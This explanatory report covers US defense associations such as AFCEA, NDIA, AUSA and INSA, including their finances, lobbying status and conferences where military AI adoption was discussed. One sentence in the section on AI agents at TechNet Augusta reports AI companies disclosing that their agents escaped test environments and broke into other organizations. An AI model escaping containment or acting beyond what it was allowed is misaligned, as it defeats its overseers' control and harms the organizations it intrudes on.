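# AFCEA International and other US defense associations: members, conferences and part in the military AI debate

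## The six associations, their members and their money

AFCEA International is a US-based nonprofit association for people who work in military communications, computing, cyber and intelligence. It is one of several defense associations: nonprofit membership bodies that bring together serving military, officials, companies and academics around defense. They run conferences, publish magazines and award scholarships, often through local chapters near military bases. Some also press Congress and the Pentagon for particular policies. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

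Five other associations do work similar to AFCEA's: the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), the Navy League and the US Naval Institute (USNI).

Officials and contractors join such bodies largely to meet each other. *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security*, AFCEA's recruiting brochure, lists benefits for both groups. Government and military attendees pay no registration fee at the flagship events. They can earn the continuing-education credits that keep their cyber certifications valid, and they make contacts for when they leave service. Companies get speaking slots, discounted exhibit space and a listing in a directory that draws more than 5,000 visits a month. Federal procurement rules restrict private contact between officials and bidders once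 a competition opens, so much of the useful talk has to happen earlier, and conferences make that easy.

### What each association covers

AFCEA organizes itself around a technical field, C5I, the military's shorthand for command, control, communications, computers, cyber and intelligence. An Army signal officer, a NATO official and a cloud-computing salesman can all belong on equal terms. According to AFCEA's *Eighty Years of Connection, Innovation and Mission* (2026), military and industry leaders founded it in 1946 as the Armed Forces Communications Association, to maintain wartime working relationships in peacetime. They added "Electronics" to the name in 1954. The history gives no date for the later change to "AFCEA International", and although the association files its taxes under the short name, its mission statement still spells out the long one.

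AFCEA counts more than 30,000 individual members, over 1,700 corporate members and about 140 chapters in some 30 countries. It has a Brussels office for its European work. Bruce Crawford, a retired Army lieutenant general, is president and chief executive.

NDIA covers the whole defense industry, across all services and technologies. It was formed in 1997 by the merger of two older industry bodies, one of them founded in 1919. It has an in-house policy institute, the Emerging Technologies Institute. The latest tax return republished by the news organization ProPublica on its page *National Defense Industrial Association* lists David Norquist, a former deputy secretary of defense, as chief executive.

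AUSA and the Navy League are each tied to a part of the armed forces. AUSA, founded in 1950, brings together soldiers, Army civilians, retirees and the companies that equip them. ProPublica's *Association Of The United State Army Inc*, which covers the year to June 2025, lists Robert B. Brown, a retired Army general, as head of the staff. Phebe Novakovic, who then ran General Dynamics, chaired the board that year, and Christopher Kubasik, who then ran L3Harris, sat on it. Both companies are large Army contractors.

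The Navy League is older and more civilian. It was founded in 1902 with the support of President Theodore Roosevelt, according to Daffy's charity directory entry, *Navy League of the United States*. It backs the Navy, Marine Corps, Coast Guard and US-flag merchant marine, and provides money and volunteers for youth programs such as the Naval Sea Cadet Corps. Michael Stevens was chief executive in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Navy League Of The United States National Headquarters*.

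INSA serves the US government's intelligence agencies, known together as the intelligence community, and the companies that work for them. It began in 1979 under another name. ProPublica's *Intelligence And National Security Alliance Inc* lists Suzanne Wilson Heckenberg as president on the tax return for the year ending September 2024. AFCEA's intelligence work overlaps almost completely with INSA's, which helps explain why the two run a conference together.

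The Naval Institute differs from the other five associations. Naval officers founded it at Annapolis in 1873 as a place to argue about their profession, and it is still a forum for professional debate about the sea services. Unlike the Navy League, which campaigns for the Navy, it publishes officers who disagree with the service. ProPublica's *United States Naval Institute* lists Raymond Spicer, a rear admiral, as the institute's chief executive and publisher in 2024.

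Some people have held leadership posts at more than one of the associations. William Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was an NDIA director in 2022 and chaired AFCEA's board in 2024. Ellen Lord was vice chair of NDIA in 2016 and of the Naval Institute in 2024.

### Tax status and lobbying

All six are exempt from federal income tax, under either section 501(c)(3) or section 501(c)(6) of the tax code. Section 501(c)(3) covers charities and educational bodies. Donors can deduct gifts to these organizations, which in exchange may not support candidates for office or make lobbying a substantial part of what they do. Section 501(c)(6) covers business leagues, which may lobby freely on matters that bear on their members' common business interests, but gifts to them are not deductible.

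AFCEA says it is a 501(c)(6) organization, or business league, and Siviq's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association*, a copy of its return for the year to September 2024, confirms this. ProPublica lists INSA as a business league too. NDIA, AUSA, the Navy League and the Naval Institute are charitable and educational organizations, according to their returns. Each business league also has an affiliated charity. AFCEA's is the AFCEA Educational Foundation, which dates from 1979 and received $225,000 from AFCEA in the year to September 2024. INSA's is the Intelligence and National Security Foundation (INSF), which pays for scholarships and public discussion, according to its *About the Foundation*.

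So AFCEA formally has far more room to lobby than the Navy League or NDIA, but those two appear to lobby more in practice. The Navy League's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists policy advocacy among the year's work, and the charity directory's entry describes the League as a voice to educate "the public and Congress". NDIA's mission statement, in Lucidodata's *National Defense Industrial Association*, commits it to "advance and advocate for best practices, initiatives, and products in defense". AFCEA's mission covers only linking people and an "ethical exchange of information".

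NDIA paid its executive vice president for strategic programs and policy $497,334 in the year to September 2024. INSA employed a vice president for policy, though its revenue was about a sixth of AFCEA's. None of the eight AFCEA staff whose pay is listed on Siviq had a policy or government-affairs title.

AFCEA most likely spent almost nothing on lobbying. Siviq shows "Yes" on AFCEA's return for both "in-house lobbying only" and "subject to proxy tax", labels that could be misread as meaning that the association lobbies and owes tax on it. On the IRS form, the first question is whether the organization's only lobbying was in-house spending of $2,000 or less, and the second is whether it takes membership dues. Siviq's *Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association International* lists the same answers for the previous year.

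An association that doesn't lobby may still hold a status that allows it, probably in part because a business league can openly promote its members' commercial interests, while a charity has to show that its trade show is educational. Money may be one reason not to lobby. Member companies cannot deduct the part of their dues spent on lobbying, and an association that lobbies must either tell them how much that is or pay a tax on it. Keeping lobbying spending under $2,000 avoids these rules. Officials may also feel safer speaking at events run by a group that is not petitioning their department, but this can't be a major reason, since AUSA and NDIA advocate and still attract plenty of officials.

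### Where the money comes from

The figures below come from each association's latest available Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organizations file. On the form, "program services" means income an organization earns from its own work, such as exhibit fees, registrations, advertising, and dues that buy members a service. Crawford is listed as head as of 2026, and the other heads are those named on the returns.

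| Association | Founded | Organized around | Tax status | Head | Total revenue | From program services | Return copied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFCEA | 1946 | Technical field (C5I) | 501(c)(6) | Bruce Crawford | $26.1m (year to Sept 2024) | 90.8% | Siviq |
| NDIA | 1997 | Defense industry | 501(c)(3) | David Norquist | $36.0m (year to Sept 2024) | 78.2% | ProPublica |
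| AUSA | 1950 | US Army | 501(c)(3) | Robert B. Brown | $50.9m (year to June 2025) | 62.3% | ProPublica |
| INSA | 1979 | Intelligence community | 501(c)(6) | Suzanne Wilson Heckenberg | $4.2m (year to Sept 2024) | 99.9% | ProPublica |
| Navy League | 1902 | Sea services | 501(c)(3) | Michael Stevens | $13.6m (2024) | 71.9% | ProPublica |
| USNI | 1873 | Debate about the sea services | 501(c)(3) | Raymond Spicer | $11.0m (2024) | 37.3% | ProPublica |

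AUSA's lead comes partly from asset sales, which brought in $11.8 million, nearly a quarter of its total. Without asset sales and investment income, AUSA took in about $36 million, NDIA $28 million and AFCEA $24 million. Program services supply 88% of this income at AUSA, 99% at NDIA and 98% at AFCEA.

The Siviq and ProPublica summaries combine events, dues and publications into a single program-services line, so they don't show how much of AFCEA's income comes from each. AFCEA's spending gives a fair idea of the split. It spent $25.0 million in the year to September 2024, including $11.4 million on conferences and meetings. Its five highest-paid contractors all worked on events. They included a Georgia hotel and the firm that manages exhibits, sponsors and registration, which received $2.8 million.

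The pandemic gives a second clue to how much income comes from events, because dues and subscriptions can continue when convention centers close. AFCEA's revenue fell 31%, from $18.6 million in the year to September 2019 to $12.8 million two years later, then rose to $22.4 million in 2022. Revenue fell even though, by AFCEA's account, webinars run by its magazine were "adding significantly to AFCEA's coffers". Events must therefore have brought in about a third of its income before the pandemic, and probably much more. NDIA's program income fell 59% over the same two years.

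The Navy League's dependence on events is even clearer. Its program income fell from $6.4 million in 2019 to $462,115 in 2020. Its *Form 990* for 2023 appears to credit $6.3 million to Sea-Air-Space, its yearly exposition, or about 60% of its total revenue of $10.4 million.

The Naval Institute got 31.0% of its 2024 revenue from sales of inventory, which for a body with its own press means mainly books, and another 30.4% from contributions. It is the only one of the six for which the summaries show a large income from publishing, and it could lose a conference with less damage than the others.

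AFCEA has to fill its exhibit halls every year because its reserves are small. Its net assets of $11.6 million would cover less than six months of spending, while NDIA's $72.9 million would last about two years and AUSA's $127.8 million more than three. AFCEA also ran a deficit of $2.4 million in the year to September 2023, before recovering to a surplus of $1.1 million.

AFCEA's total probably leaves out most of what its chapters earn. The Montgomery, Alabama, chapter files its own return, with revenue of about $203,000 in 2024 according to ProPublica's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association*. AFCEA does count chapter events when it advertises "hundreds" of conferences and symposia a year. Cause IQ's *Program areas at AFCEA* puts the association's own number at about 15.

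### The neutral-forum claim

AFCEA writes that it served from the beginning as a "neutral forum grounded in trust", where government, industry and academia could deal with each other openly. Its brochure for companies is more commercial, listing "brand exposure to key government buyers and decision-makers" and "pipeline building through lead generation" among the benefits of membership. AFCEA tells firms they can "win business" through the contacts they make, and calls itself their "federal marketing partner". In the brochure, Bob Bauman, who runs a company called Trusted Systems, praises exhibiting "with the auspices of AFCEA behind us", so for him, at least, AFCEA's name works as a kind of endorsement.

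The evidence mostly supports the claim that AFCEA is neutral, if "neutral" means that it takes no side between competing companies or between bills in Congress. Membership is open to companies of every size, small businesses have their own events, and rivals can exhibit in the same hall. AFCEA also does almost no lobbying. However, large companies can afford more sponsorship than small ones.

The case is much weaker between buyers and sellers. Officials attend free and companies pay to reach them, so sellers fund the forum. Exhibitors don't rent stands to argue that the Army should buy less software. A panelist may still make that argument, but the whole business model depends on satisfying exhibitors. AFCEA also tells prospective members that together they form "a unified professional voice", which is hard to reconcile with being only a forum.

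AFCEA is better described as an open marketplace than as a neutral forum. It reported 101 voting board members, all independent, who sign conflict-of-interest statements every year. This offers limited reassurance, because "independent" on a Form 990 refers to a director's financial ties to the association itself, and a director whose employer sells to the Pentagon can still qualify. Officials do benefit from the association, for example through free training and an early look at what the market can supply.

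### Other bodies a reader will meet

The Air & Space Forces Association does for the Air Force and Space Force roughly what AUSA does for the Army. Impala's *Air & Space Forces Association*, an automated profile, lists the Northrop Grumman Foundation among its donors in 2025. Two smaller groups also work in the space field. The Space Force Association had revenue of $2.7 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Space Force Association*, and the National Security Space Association had $2.5 million, according to ProPublica's *National Security Space Association Inc*. The Aerospace Industries Association, by contrast, is a trade association of manufacturers, and lobbying for them is a core part of its work. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, is unrelated to AFCEA's TechNet conferences.

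## Conferences that AFCEA runs with the Naval Institute and INSA

AFCEA co-sponsors two yearly national conferences, organizing and branding each with another association. WEST is a naval conference in San Diego, run with the Naval Institute. The Intelligence and National Security Summit is an unclassified conference near Washington, run with INSA.

AFCEA used to hold an intelligence symposium every fall, and INSA held its own summit for much the same people. According to Middlebury's *Intelligence and National Security Summit, Washington, D.C*, the two replaced these events with the joint Summit in September 2014. The change suggests that associations hold joint conferences because they then need only one exhibit hall, and agency directors have one invitation to accept instead of two.

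AFCEA brings technical members and exhibitors to the conferences and covers them in its magazine, SIGNAL. Eight of the 25 news items that INSA (2026) listed for that year's Summit came from SIGNAL. The Naval Institute brings the officers who read and write for its magazine, *Proceedings*. In its *2025 Media Kit*, the Institute offered advertisers extra distribution of the January issue at WEST. It also told them that 79% of readers neither belonged to the Navy League nor read the League's magazine, so a company could not easily reach the same officers through the League.

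INSA brings intelligence contractors and former officials to the Summit, and they are often the same people. Letitia Long took part in the first Summit as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA, 2014). In 2026 she moderated the panel of agency leaders as INSA's chairwoman. Two of the other four plenary moderators that year were retired Army lieutenant generals who now work in business, one of them at the contractor Booz Allen.

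The partners do not appear to publish how they divide the income from either event. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that all its conferences together brought in $899,649 in 2019 and cost $543,832, more than half of it in staff pay. Only about $230,000 went on the conferences and meetings themselves, which is probably too little to stage WEST, a three-day exhibition in a convention center. AFCEA most likely pays most of WEST's bills, with the institute receiving a share or a fee. The San Diego Tourism Authority's planning sheet, *WEST 2026* (2026), also presents WEST as an AFCEA event, with the institute's initials in the subtitle.

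The Naval Institute's conference income rose to $1.06 million in 2020, the year the Navy League's program income fell sharply. The institute probably avoided a similar drop because WEST is held in winter, and the 2020 conference took place before the pandemic closed convention centers.

### WEST

The WEST conference was in its 36th year in 2026, according to a Navy photo caption, *USNI and AFCEA WEST 2026* (Fluegel, 2026). The San Diego Tourism Authority (SDTA) forecast attendance of 9,000, the same as its forecast in *WEST 2025* (2025).

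The 2026 conference ran from February 10 to 12. Adm. Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, spoke at the start, and John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, spoke at the end (Chen, 2026, *NAVWAR Highlights Readiness and Sailor Self-Sufficiency as Top Priorities at 2026 WEST*). The Navy also held its own digital symposium in the same building. AFCEA's online program had 134 entries, but these included the symposium's sessions and registration desk hours.

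Caudle was blunt about the Navy's use of AI. "I am not satisfied with where we are in our AI journey," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy CNO is ‘all ahead flank’ on AI*. He sorted the technology into three uses:

- finding trends across the force, such as which sailors are likely to have a motorcycle accident
- recognizing things, whether an object on the seabed, a target or a license plate at a base gate
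- taking over repetitive tasks, such as adapting an old work order for a pump seal

Much of this has little to do with combat. Caudle expected AI to reduce jobs ashore more than crews at sea.

During questions, an attendee told Caudle that the Navy was the only service without an AI strategy and that junior officers led its AI task forces. Caudle answered that an older strategy was still valid, but he agreed that the Navy was "not there yet". AFCEA's *What the Navy's New Hedge Strategy Means for Industry* (2026), a SIGNAL article, reports the exchange, which supports AFCEA's claim to run an open forum. The rest of the article is more favorable, quoting four people from Ultra Maritime, Cisco, MANTECH and Appian who all approved of the speech.

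Phelan spoke mainly about the Golden Fleet, the Trump administration's plan to build more warships and revive the shipbuilding industry, and he called unmanned systems a core element of it. In the U.S. Navy's published text of the speech, he said he had found more than 200 unmanned-systems efforts spread over six program offices and nine funding lines, many of them duplicates. The Navy had since put them under one acquisition office. He argued that the change would open "a massive new market", because few American companies can afford a submarine production line but many could build autonomous craft. He also described a kit that lets ships collect data at sea and retrain AI models with it, and a $100 million prize for software that can command unmanned systems from different manufacturers.

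Phelan's speech was a pitch from the Navy, as buyer, to its suppliers, and the hosts welcomed it. AFCEA's *Navy Secretary Aims To Cut Out Bureaucracy, Accelerate Innovation* (2026) quotes Susan Lawrence, the association's president at the time, calling the speech "a great conclusion" to the week. She added that Phelan's industry experience backed his view of how to move the department forward quickly. Her comments went beyond a host's usual thanks and went some way toward endorsing his program. Phelan lost his post that April, as Marine Log's *Phelan out as Secretary of the Navy* (2026) reported.

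KPBS, San Diego's public broadcaster, gave a less enthusiastic account. *Pentagon primes defense industry for AI windfall at San Diego conference* (2026) counted at least 38 panels that were about AI or had even one AI expert on them, and reported that panelists "consistently struggled to make the use-case" for the technology. Stuart Wagner, the Navy's chief AI officer, said that its effect on warfare "is not yet knowable". Christopher Grady, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Pentagon had ordered people to use AI before teaching them how, including how to write a prompt properly.

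GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from WEST 2026* (2026) described a shift from people "in the loop" to people "on the loop" in work such as image analysis and logistics. A person in the loop approves each step, while a person on the loop supervises an automated process and steps in when something looks wrong. The summary also reported that the Navy's next manual for its maritime operations centers would include AI-enabled planning.

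The Navy had its own space on the exhibit floor, the Information Warfare Pavilion, with displays, demonstrations and short talks. The pavilion was in its 11th year, according to *NAVIFOR Showcases Information Warfare Dominance at AFCEA WEST 2026* (Rodriguez, 2026). Vice Adm. Mike Vernazza, who commands the Navy's information forces, used its stage to promote a new AI master's degree for officers. Small-business staff from the command that buys the Navy's information systems were there to meet companies.

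Meetings with Navy officials may matter more to exhibitors than the speeches do. At WEST 2025, about 250 companies met officials from three Navy program offices in sessions the offices arranged (Chen, 2025, *NAVWAR at WEST 2025*). Companies can also buy publicity from the organizers. AFCEA's *WEST 2026 Coverage* (2026) carried a sponsor's promotion for a large language model, including the company's suite number, on the same page as SIGNAL's editorial coverage.

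The 2025 conference, from January 28 to 30, covered some of the same topics. One panel discussed software for Replicator, a Pentagon effort to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly. Rear Adm. Seiko Okano told the panel that slow adoption was a problem of culture, not technology. A Navy laboratory showed a robot dog for ship maintenance and a simulation tool that its developers hoped to add more AI to. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to adopt AI throughout their work, and speakers at that year's WEST had to explain how they would comply.

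### The Intelligence and National Security Summit

The Summit is smaller than WEST but has grown. More than 1,300 people attended in 2016, according to GlobeNewswire's *DNI Coats and Homeland Security Advisor Tom Bossert to Keynote 2017 Intelligence* (2017). INSA (2025) counted more than 2,100 at the 2025 edition, held on September 18 and 19 at National Harbor, Maryland. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported an expected attendance of more than 2,000 for the 2026 edition, on August 26 and 27 in Bethesda.

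Its speakers have become somewhat less senior. The 2017 program advertised the leaders of the six main intelligence agencies, the Director of National Intelligence and members of Congress. In 2026 the DIA sent its director, but the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Reconnaissance Office sent deputies, and INSA's list of speakers includes no members of Congress. The list also includes nobody from a civil-liberties group, although the organizers said in 2014 that they wanted a dialogue on the agencies' "transparency and accountability".

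Ticket prices show which attendees help pay for others. The table compares prices for the 2025 Summit (INSA, 2025) with those for WEST 2026 (GovEvents, *WEST Conference and Exhibition*). Where there are two figures, the lower is for early booking.

| Ticket | Summit 2025 | WEST 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government and military | Free | Free |
| Association member | $775 / $850 | $895 / $945 |
| Small-business member | No separate price | $795 / $875 |
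| Nonmember | $875 / $925 | $1,095 / $1,145 |
| Faculty | $225 | No separate price |
| Student | $50 | No separate price |

A contractor would have paid $9,250 to send ten nonmembers to the Summit at the later rate, while an agency could send ten officials for free. Ticket sales alone can't raise very much, though. Even if all 2,100 people had paid the top price, the two associations would have shared about $1.9 million before costs, and an unknown number of those people paid nothing.

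At the 2026 conference, Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, said his agency wanted "access to all the models" on the commercial market. A June executive order had put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which new models are good enough at hacking to need extra testing under a voluntary scheme. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a version on government systems, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies.

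At the time, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in court over the limits Anthropic puts on military uses of its models. INSA's summary of the sessions doesn't mention the dispute, even though one of the five plenaries was about scaling AI through alliances with industry.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in that plenary that the Army's artillery school teaches that a corps-level cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, "we were executing more than 1,000 a day", he said, with a total of 13,000 in 38 days. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026) printed these figures without comment, but 13,000 in 38 days is about 340 a day, so the figure of 1,000 can only describe the busiest days. Stanley was also comparing one planning cell with what seems to have been a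 whole campaign, which makes the gain look larger than it was. His figures also don't measure how many of the strikes hit the right thing.

Stanley was franker about the Pentagon's general progress, saying it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go". At the time, GenAI.mil, the department's internal chatbot service, offered Google's Gemini, and he expected to add ChatGPT and Grok soon. His office had also taken over the Maven Smart System that spring and planned to extend it to more of the military services. He worried about staffing because software engineers can do the same work for a contractor on better terms.

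The DIA was at an earlier stage. Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney told the same audience that his team was on a 90-day sprint to build an AI platform for the whole agency, with a gateway called ChatDIA. The team was connecting older datasets through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside data and tools. The agency had three levels of AI training. Kinney expected analysts to build their own AI agents one day.

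Another DIA official, Greg Ryckman, gave the clearest warning. He said that analysts who avoid AI risk becoming irrelevant, but that those who depend on it too early may never learn to judge its output. He said a driver who knows the area will notice when a navigation app suggests a bad route, unlike one who has always followed the app. Kosiba made a similar point about the law, promising that a person would always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI was legal. Neither explained how people would keep checking as the volume of machine output grew, even though officials at the Summit gave volume as their reason for wanting AI.

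### Joint events at chapter level

AFCEA's San Diego chapter also helps run the yearly workshop on Naval Applications of Machine Learning (NAML) with the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a Navy laboratory that started the workshop in 2016. Nearly 800 people attended the tenth one, from March 2 to 5, 2026 (Ciciora, 2026, *NIWC Pacific, AFCEA International San Diego host NAML 2026*). The laboratory leads the technical program, so the chapter presumably handles much of the practical organization.

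WEST's main sessions feature admirals, senior officials and executives, while the workshop focuses on research. GovEvents' *Naval Applications of Machine Learning 2026* shows that contributors to the 2026 edition had to answer a call for presentations by early December. The program included more than 200 talks, posters, tutorials and demonstrations. Many dealt with technical problems, such as how to make a model work with little data or power and how to check that it is safe to rely on. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) gives an example, a short talk on testing whether models that detect objects at sea can be trusted.

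The workshop is also less open than WEST or the Summit. Some of its exchanges are classified, and Kitware, a software company, gave its talks in a restricted session. Companies attend, and the Navy's acquisition staff come to look for usable technology, so the workshop isn't purely academic. But researchers there can show a model's failures to people able to check the work, which is hard to do from a sales stand.

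It is unclear how often AFCEA runs events with NDIA, AUSA or the Navy League. None of the three co-sponsors WEST, the Summit or the San Diego workshop. But AFCEA's roughly 140 chapters arrange their own events, and they could easily have local partnerships with those groups that are not widely known.

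## Conferences that compete for the same speakers and exhibitors

AFCEA also runs the TechNet conferences, without a national partner. TechNet Cyber is in Baltimore, and AFCEA's *2026 TechNet Cyber Innovation Showcase* (2026) gives its dates as June 2 to 4. The Pentagon's top cyber policy official talked there about coordinating AI adoption across the department, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon is shaping its next cyber strategy*. TechNet Augusta, in Georgia, is for the Army's network specialists. TechNet Indo-Pacific meets in Honolulu, and TechNet Emergence covers new technology. These last three conferences and WEST each have a rival run by another association.

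Competition for speakers and exhibitors is strongest in late summer. In 2026, TechNet Augusta ended on August 20, the Intelligence and National Security Summit opened on August 26, NDIA scheduled its technology conference for September 9, and AUSA's annual meeting began on October 12. A company selling AI software to the Army might want to be at all four and would have to pay for them within about eight weeks.

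AFCEA and AUSA both sell next year's space at this year's event. AFCEA opened sales for TechNet Augusta 2027 on site in August 2026. According to AUSA's *2026 Annual Meeting Space Draft*, AUSA ranks its corporate members on an "Order of Merit List" and gives each an appointment to choose a booth during the previous year's meeting. The company pays a nonrefundable 10% deposit and the rest by early April. The same office sells leftover booths at AUSA's other shows. Many exhibitors have therefore committed part of next year's budget before a rival organizer can make them an offer.

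### TechNet Augusta and the AUSA annual meeting

The two main Army events mostly cover different subjects. TechNet Augusta is held near Fort Gordon, where the Army trains its signal and cyber soldiers, and the Army Cyber Center of Excellence there helps AFCEA with the conference. The 2026 theme was command and control and how to disrupt an enemy's, according to AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2026*. *NETCOM showcases capabilities at TechNet Augusta 2026* (Archer, 2026) reports that specialists from the command that runs the Army's global network gave sessions on identity management, classified directory services and secure networking. Those subjects would probably attract few people at a general Army event.

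AUSA's meeting, held from October 12 to 14 at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center in Washington, is for everyone connected with the Army. GovEvents' *2026 AUSA Annual Meeting & Exposition* lists the audience as regular soldiers, the Guard, the Reserve, civilians and family members. AUSA advertised more than 40,000 attendees from over 100 countries, and AUSA (2026) promised more than 750 exhibits in five halls. These are promotional figures from before the event. Foreign governments also treat the meeting as a market. The Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *AUSA Annual Meeting 2026* (2026) invited Canadian companies to apply to take part and listed cybersecurity, AI and machine learning among the specialties it wanted.

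The events share speakers. Joseph Welch, who oversees the Army's purchases of command-and-control systems, gave the opening keynote at Augusta in 2026. He announced that the Army would extend Next Generation Command and Control, its new system for sharing battlefield data, to I Corps later that year, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026). U.S. Army's *Accelerating Transformation* records that he had discussed the same program on a panel at AUSA's meeting the previous October. Competition is sharper for exhibitors than for speakers, because an official can easily attend both events when they are two months apart, while a small exhibitor with money for one booth has to choose between them.

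### AI agents at Augusta

The main AI news at Augusta was about agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, revealed that he had set up Task Force Lexington in April to build them. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that the task force had eight to ten people. In about 45 days, they built and trained agents that copied how people in the command work. The command now has 17 "agentic mission elements", which search the Pentagon's network every day, and other agents that act as the attacker in tests.

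Eubank said the command trains each agent for one job, to the same standard as a human in that job, and then sends it on a mission with a person watching. When it makes a mistake, the staff correct it and it retrains. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he said. The audience had reason to want that assurance, because AI companies had recently disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organizations. But his statement is about who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and a person can be responsible for actions they didn't check first. Eubank called the balance a "delicate dance", because agents work so much faster than people.

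Eubank also said the command had "purposely" avoided the most capable commercial models because of their cost and the lack of rules for governing AI. Without such rules, he warned, "we're going to price ourselves out of business". This was unwelcome news for some large companies but not for smaller ones, since industry still supports the command's work. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), the SIGNAL report of the panel, omits these remarks, perhaps because he made them in an interview with DefenseScoop and not on stage. SIGNAL did report that Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications, told an audience of "mostly industry partners" that the Army needed better tools every week.

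Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, came with something to buy. Earlier in the year the Army had brought 14 companies to the Pentagon and asked them how they would respond if an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. The exercise produced about 20 possible capabilities, which Pugh's office narrowed to three projects:

- Project Griffin, in which agents that detect attacks would also respond to them, working with a human operator
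- an addition to Panoptic Junction, an existing tool that identifies threats, so that it can act on what it finds
- agents that test the security of the Army's network and of its vendors

Pugh said Griffin's agents could "perhaps in the future" respond without the operator, and acknowledged that this raised legal and policy questions. According to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, he expected the Army to ask companies for proposals on Griffin within a day or two. Officials from the offices handling the purchase planned to explain it at the conference the next day. Any company could read the published request, but those at Augusta could also hear the buyers describe what they wanted.

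### Autonomy at AUSA

Automation and unmanned systems dominated the displays at AUSA, according to Defense News' *Recap* (2026). In his speech, Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, renamed the Futures and Concepts Command, which plans the future force, as the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). *LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026) described the speech as an effort to reassure companies that the Army was still committed to modernization. Exhibitors can infer from the new name what the Army's leaders want to be seen buying, although the change doesn't fund any purchases.

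Companies had discussed Army buying with the same command earlier, at AUSA's Global Force Symposium in March. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry, sat on a panel about acquisition reform moderated by a senior vice president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *2026 AUSA Global Force Symposium Day 2* (2026) lists five people, of whom three worked for companies, including two retired Army generals.

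The background to the October meeting was Operation Jailbreak, in which the Army had asked defense companies to break into each other's systems so that machines from different makers could exchange data. Companies often build systems with closed interfaces, so a radar from one maker, for example, can't send target data to a launcher from another until somebody writes software to connect them. For decades the Army did much of this work after the equipment had reached the troops, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon*. Soldiers had to piece together a picture of the battle from several screens.

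DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026) traces the idea to Ukraine, which connected its own systems while under Russian attack, and to the war with Iran, which made defenses against cheap attack drones urgent. The U.S. Army's *Army and defense sector announce, 'Right to Integrate' hackathon sprint* (2026) lists the ten companies that joined Army Secretary Dan Driscoll in announcing the effort on May 5. They included Anduril, Palantir, Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and L3Harris. The chief executives of the last two had sat on AUSA's board the year before. The first event lasted three weeks and involved about 600 people and more than 50 companies, according to ExecutiveGov. The effort ended in late August after a second large event.

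Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* that the Army then announced it had "dismantled longstanding system silos" and proved that different vendors' machines could share data "seamlessly". This is the Army's judgment of its own project, and it claims more than a hackathon can show. The engineers who built these systems were on hand to fix whatever failed, but units in combat won't have that help and will also face an enemy jamming their radios. The links will also last only if companies keep their interfaces open after the next software update, and a company that profits from being hard to replace has a reason to close them.

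Speakers at Augusta had also discussed Jailbreak, on a panel about building systems that work together from the start, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Army Advances Interoperability, Industry Partnerships* (2026). In the week of the AUSA meeting, Eubank again explained how his command keeps people in charge of AI, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). A company that follows Army AI closely would have heard some of the same things twice.

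### A small company's choice

A hypothetical company with 30 employees sells AI software for defending Army networks. It has never exhibited at AUSA and can afford one stand. The table gives the published prices for its main options. AFCEA's *Application and Contract for Oglethorpe Prefunction Kiosks* lists the 2026 kiosk prices, its *Exhibiting Opportunities* lists the 2027 booth price, and AUSA's *Small Business Pavilion* lists the pavilion price.

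| Option | Price | Space | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augusta kiosk, 2026 | $4,200 | 1 meter wide | AFCEA corporate member with 49 or fewer employees |
| Augusta kiosk, 2026 | $5,300 | 1 meter wide | None; nonmember price |
| Augusta booth, 2027 | $5,900 | 10 by 10 feet | AFCEA corporate member with 49 or fewer employees |
| AUSA Small Business Pavilion | $7,500 | 10 by 10 feet | First-time exhibitor with under 100 employees; community membership from $370 a year |
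| AUSA booth, 2026 | $5,800 | 10 by 10 feet | National Partner membership |

AUSA charges small newcomers $1,700 more than its established exhibitors for the same floor area. The newcomers can exhibit once without becoming a National Partner, AUSA's main class of corporate membership. Including the cheapest membership, the pavilion costs at least $7,870, plus carpet. AFCEA's Augusta kiosk costs $2,570 less, even at the nonmember price. The kiosk is tiny, and exhibitors can only display things on top of it, but a software company needs little more than a screen.

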